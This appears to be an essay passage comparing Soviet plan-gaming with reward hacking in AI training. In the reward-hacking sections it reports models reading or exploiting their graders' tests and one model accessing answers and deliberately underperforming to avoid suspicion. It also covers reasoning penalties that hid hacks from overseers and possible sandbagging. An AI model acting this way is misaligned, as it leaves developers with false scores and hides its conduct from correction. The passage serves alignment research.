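The later losses add up to 1, so the extra unit earns the manager almost nothing. A manager who discounts future pay at 10% a year keeps about 0.17. A manager who finds a way to make one extra unit every year doesn't earn much more, getting 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, which adds up to no more than 2 however long the factory runs. If planners raise targets after a good year but never lower them after a bad one, a single extra unit costs the manager 0.5 in every later year, and by the fourth year the manager would have been better off without it.

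A manager who expects to move to another factory in December keeps the whole 1. The ratchet therefore depends on the planners' use of past results and the manager's stake in future targets, not on the unit.

Managers responded by hiding resources. Harrison describes a cotton farm in Uzbekistan with undeclared fields and a textile factory near Vladimir with machines that weren't in its plan. Such reserves also protected managers against late deliveries, so the ratchet wasn't the only reason to keep them. *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, a Soviet discussion of economic reform, concedes that figures for overfulfilling the plan are an incomplete guide, because a factory with a demanding plan may not exceed it.

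The obvious remedy is to promise not to change the target. From 1967 the Shchekino Chemical Combine could keep part of the wages it saved by cutting staff. P. Sharov, who ran it, reported that within four years it had cut 1,039 of its 6,800 workers and that labour productivity had risen by 226%. The cuts alone would have raised output per worker by only about 18%, so most of the gain had other causes, but the combine had evidently been employing about a thousand people it didn't need.

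### Paying for one task among several

Unmeasured work is still a problem even when reports are honest and the target is fixed. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how an employer should pay someone who does several tasks when only some can be measured. They assumed that people will do some work without a bonus because they don't dislike the first few hours.

Suppose an engineer will happily work ten hours a day and doesn't mind how she divides them between building machines and checking them. The value of her work is the hours of building multiplied by the hours of checking. If her employer pays her a salary and asks her to divide her time equally, the value is 5 × 5 = 25. If the employer adds a bonus for each machine built, she may work twelve hours, but she spends them all on building, and the value falls to 12 × 0 = 0.

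In their model, when the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, the best bonus rate is (for given levels of risk and noise) proportional to

B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, and k is how much effort on the second task is lost for each unit gained on the first. If building is worth 10 an hour, checking is worth 16 and k is 0.5, the result is 2, so the bonus should be small. If checking is worth 20 or more, there should be no bonus at all. When work on one task makes the other easier, k is negative and a strong bonus helps both.

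This explains thick steel better than laziness or dishonesty does. It applies only partly to AI. Models have no equivalent of a salary, because they learn nothing from reinforcement learning without rewards, but a developer can train them less hard on whatever is measurable. The theorem about omitted features supports the same advice without assuming that work is tiring.

### Honest managers and bad orders

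Granick (1978) framed the Soviet problem as reconciling managers' private interests with social welfare as the planners defined it, but the planners' definition could also be wrong. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), the economic historian Robert Allen argues that bad investment decisions at the top, such as refitting obsolete factories and developing expensive resources in Siberia, did much to slow Soviet growth after 1970. On that view, even managers who followed orders would have wasted money.

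Rough arithmetic supports Allen's explanation over one that blames false reports alone. If most managers exaggerated by 2% or 3%, their lies can't explain a large shortfall in what people had to live on, whereas a factory that nobody needs wastes its whole cost. But the two causes are hard to separate, because planners chose investments partly from managers' figures, and those managers asked for far more materials than they needed.

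One way to divide the blame is to imagine replacing either the managers or the measure. In this table, a perfect measure records exactly how far a factory has fulfilled the plan.

| Failure | Honest managers, same measure | Perfect measure, same managers |
|---|---|---|
| Steel is too thick | Shrinks, if managers know what customers need | Stops |
| Reports include goods that don't exist | Stops | Stops only if nobody can falsify the record |
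| Factories hide capacity | Stops | Continues while success raises the target |
| The plan orders the wrong goods | Continues | Continues |

The unit was therefore the main cause of the first failure. Managers' interests caused the second and third, but only because of how the planners paid managers and set their targets.

### Cheating the grader

Reward hacking doesn't require a motive. If long answers score well, training makes them more common, whether or not the model represents the idea of a score. Wang and colleagues sort reward hacks by what the model exploits. A model may exaggerate surface features such as length or flattery, reach the right answer by a shortcut and invent the reasoning, take advantage of what a judge fails to notice, or interfere with the tests. Exaggerating surface features resembles rolling thick steel, while interfering with the tests resembles writing receipts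 for potatoes that don't exist.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases of recent models gaming the measure. A 2025 study found that versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through training often searched for the program that would grade them and read it. In 2026 the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol on tasks with hidden tests, and the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about those tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

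The GPT‑5.6 Sol case also shows the limits of one standard defence. Manheim recommends keeping parts of a measure secret, choosing them at random, or settling them only after the work is done. A factory director who doesn't know whether planners will count tonnes or square metres can't safely roll the sheet too thick or too thin. But hidden tests no longer protect a score once a model finds them, which a capable model may be able to do.

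Nove's point about constant cheating applies here too, though this is an inference. If newer models cheat more often than older ones and the graders don't notice, rising scores will overstate how fast the models are improving. Developers look for such behaviour. Anthropic, for example, tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for reward hacking before releasing them in 2025.

Exploiting gaps in the measure is the Soviet failure that applies most directly to AI systems, because it requires only a gap and a search thorough enough to find it.

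### Whose side the model takes

A factory director wanted money, promotion and a quiet life before anyone gave him a target, whereas a trained model's tendencies come partly from the target itself. Targets also influenced which managers became directors, though. If 10% of managers cheat and cheats are twice as likely to win each promotion, they will make up 18% of the next rank and 31% of the one above. But promotion only selects among people, while training changes the model itself.

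Training might make a model's behaviour depend on what the model believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that this is true. This differs from reward hacking, because a model might have learned to skip difficult tests without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeking model behaves well as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Watching an ordinary model therefore can't show whether it is reward-seeking.

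The researchers instead made two copies of a model and changed what each believed by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. If the first used double quotation marks 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points would mean that the model leaned towards the grader's preference. A negative gap would mean that it leaned towards the leadership's.

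The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a model that reads an odd preference in its instructions may disbelieve it or suspect a test. They included two rival authorities because they had drawn a wrong conclusion from an earlier version of the experiment with only one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

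To check the method, the team trained three models, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the lean towards the grader grew during training. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against the leadership, or either against EU law, so the later versions hadn't simply become more obedient to whatever they read.

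In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents describe | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

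A model loyal to the leadership would break its promise more often in the second row than in the first. The late version broke it far less often in the second. It already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the main change was the fall to 9% when it believed that the grader valued honesty. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, on falsifying records, showed a similar pattern.

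These results come from unfinished versions of one model, and mostly from coding. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed in the other two. The researchers can't rule out that the documents differed in some unnoticed way that favoured one authority. Even so, the method identified models that other researchers had trained to cheat. For one style of code, the average lean towards the grader was 33 points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version trained to reward-hack. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15.

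Training would plausibly have this effect because general strategies earn rewards on more tasks than narrow ones. If a model trains on a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works on one of them earns a reward only there, while working out what the grader rewards pays off on all hundred. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for such pressures and predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

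This makes a better measure a less reliable remedy for models than for managers. Planners who found one could expect self-interested directors to follow it without changing what the directors wanted. Better rewards also improve what a reward-seeking model does under supervision. But if the model correctly guesses what each new grader rewards, it scores as well as a model that shares the developers' aims, so training doesn't correct its aims. The two models behave differently only when the grader is absent or mistaken.

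### Silencing the evidence

A developer who sees a model discuss a cheat in its written reasoning may want to penalise the model for writing about it. Google once did this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what a model wrote while reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effect in a passage quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. This happened in a small training run that Google didn't use for any released model.

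Over the run, words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

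Soviet leaders also tried punishing the false reporting they could detect. After a secret decree in July 1946, prosecutors charged 249 people with false reporting in four months, and the courts convicted 242 of them. By the following June, there were so few new cases that the Russian justice minister asked to stop sending monthly reports. Yet party investigators found further waves of fraud around 1952 and 1960. By 1960 buyers and sellers typically committed fraud together, in schemes that involved more than 12 people on average. Court figures had been a poor guide to how much fraud there was, just as mentions of hacking were a poor guide to how much hacking there was in Google's run.

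The closest Soviet parallel to penalizing a model's written reasoning may be retaliation against informants. Many frauds came to light because somebody inside the factory complained to the authorities, and colleagues and superiors commonly retaliated. A model's written reasoning can similarly reveal cheating to developers, and penalizing it discourages disclosure more directly than it discourages cheating.

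The human and AI cases differ in intent. The officials in Ovruch knew that the potatoes didn't exist and agreed on a story. In Google's run, training penalized certain words and so made them rarer, which could happen without any plan to deceive. Claude Mythos's degraded solution is closer to what the officials did, because its reasoning referred to the chance that someone would check. A model working alone also has no accomplices who might inform on it, whereas people who collude have to trust each other. Harrison found suspiciously few trials with three to five defendants, and infers that groups of that size were the best at avoiding detection because they were big enough to agree on a story and small enough to keep to it.

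Developers have better tools than the party's investigators did. They can repeat a training run without the penalty, compare the two runs, and examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic's researchers, whose work Højmark and colleagues summarise, found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the task nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal activity, but it may become less trustworthy as models learn to control it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it didn't yet exist.

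### Holding back effort

The ratchet carries over least well, although ordinary training has something similar. GRPO scores a group of answers and compares each score with the group's average. If two answers score 6 and 8, the average is 7, so the algorithm makes the better answer more likely. Once the model scores 8 every time, the algorithm no longer reinforces an 8, but it would reinforce a 9. It never penalizes the earlier answer for having raised the average, though. A Soviet manager lost 0.5 the next year for doing well, whereas the model loses nothing, so this kind of training gives it no reason to hold back.

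A model could have a reason to do badly on a test if developers use the results to decide whether to restrict or retrain it, much as a manager gained by concealing a machine. The model would need both a preference about its future and an understanding of how developers use the results, and exploiting a flawed reward doesn't show that it has either. Google's safety report treats deliberate underperformance separately from cheating.
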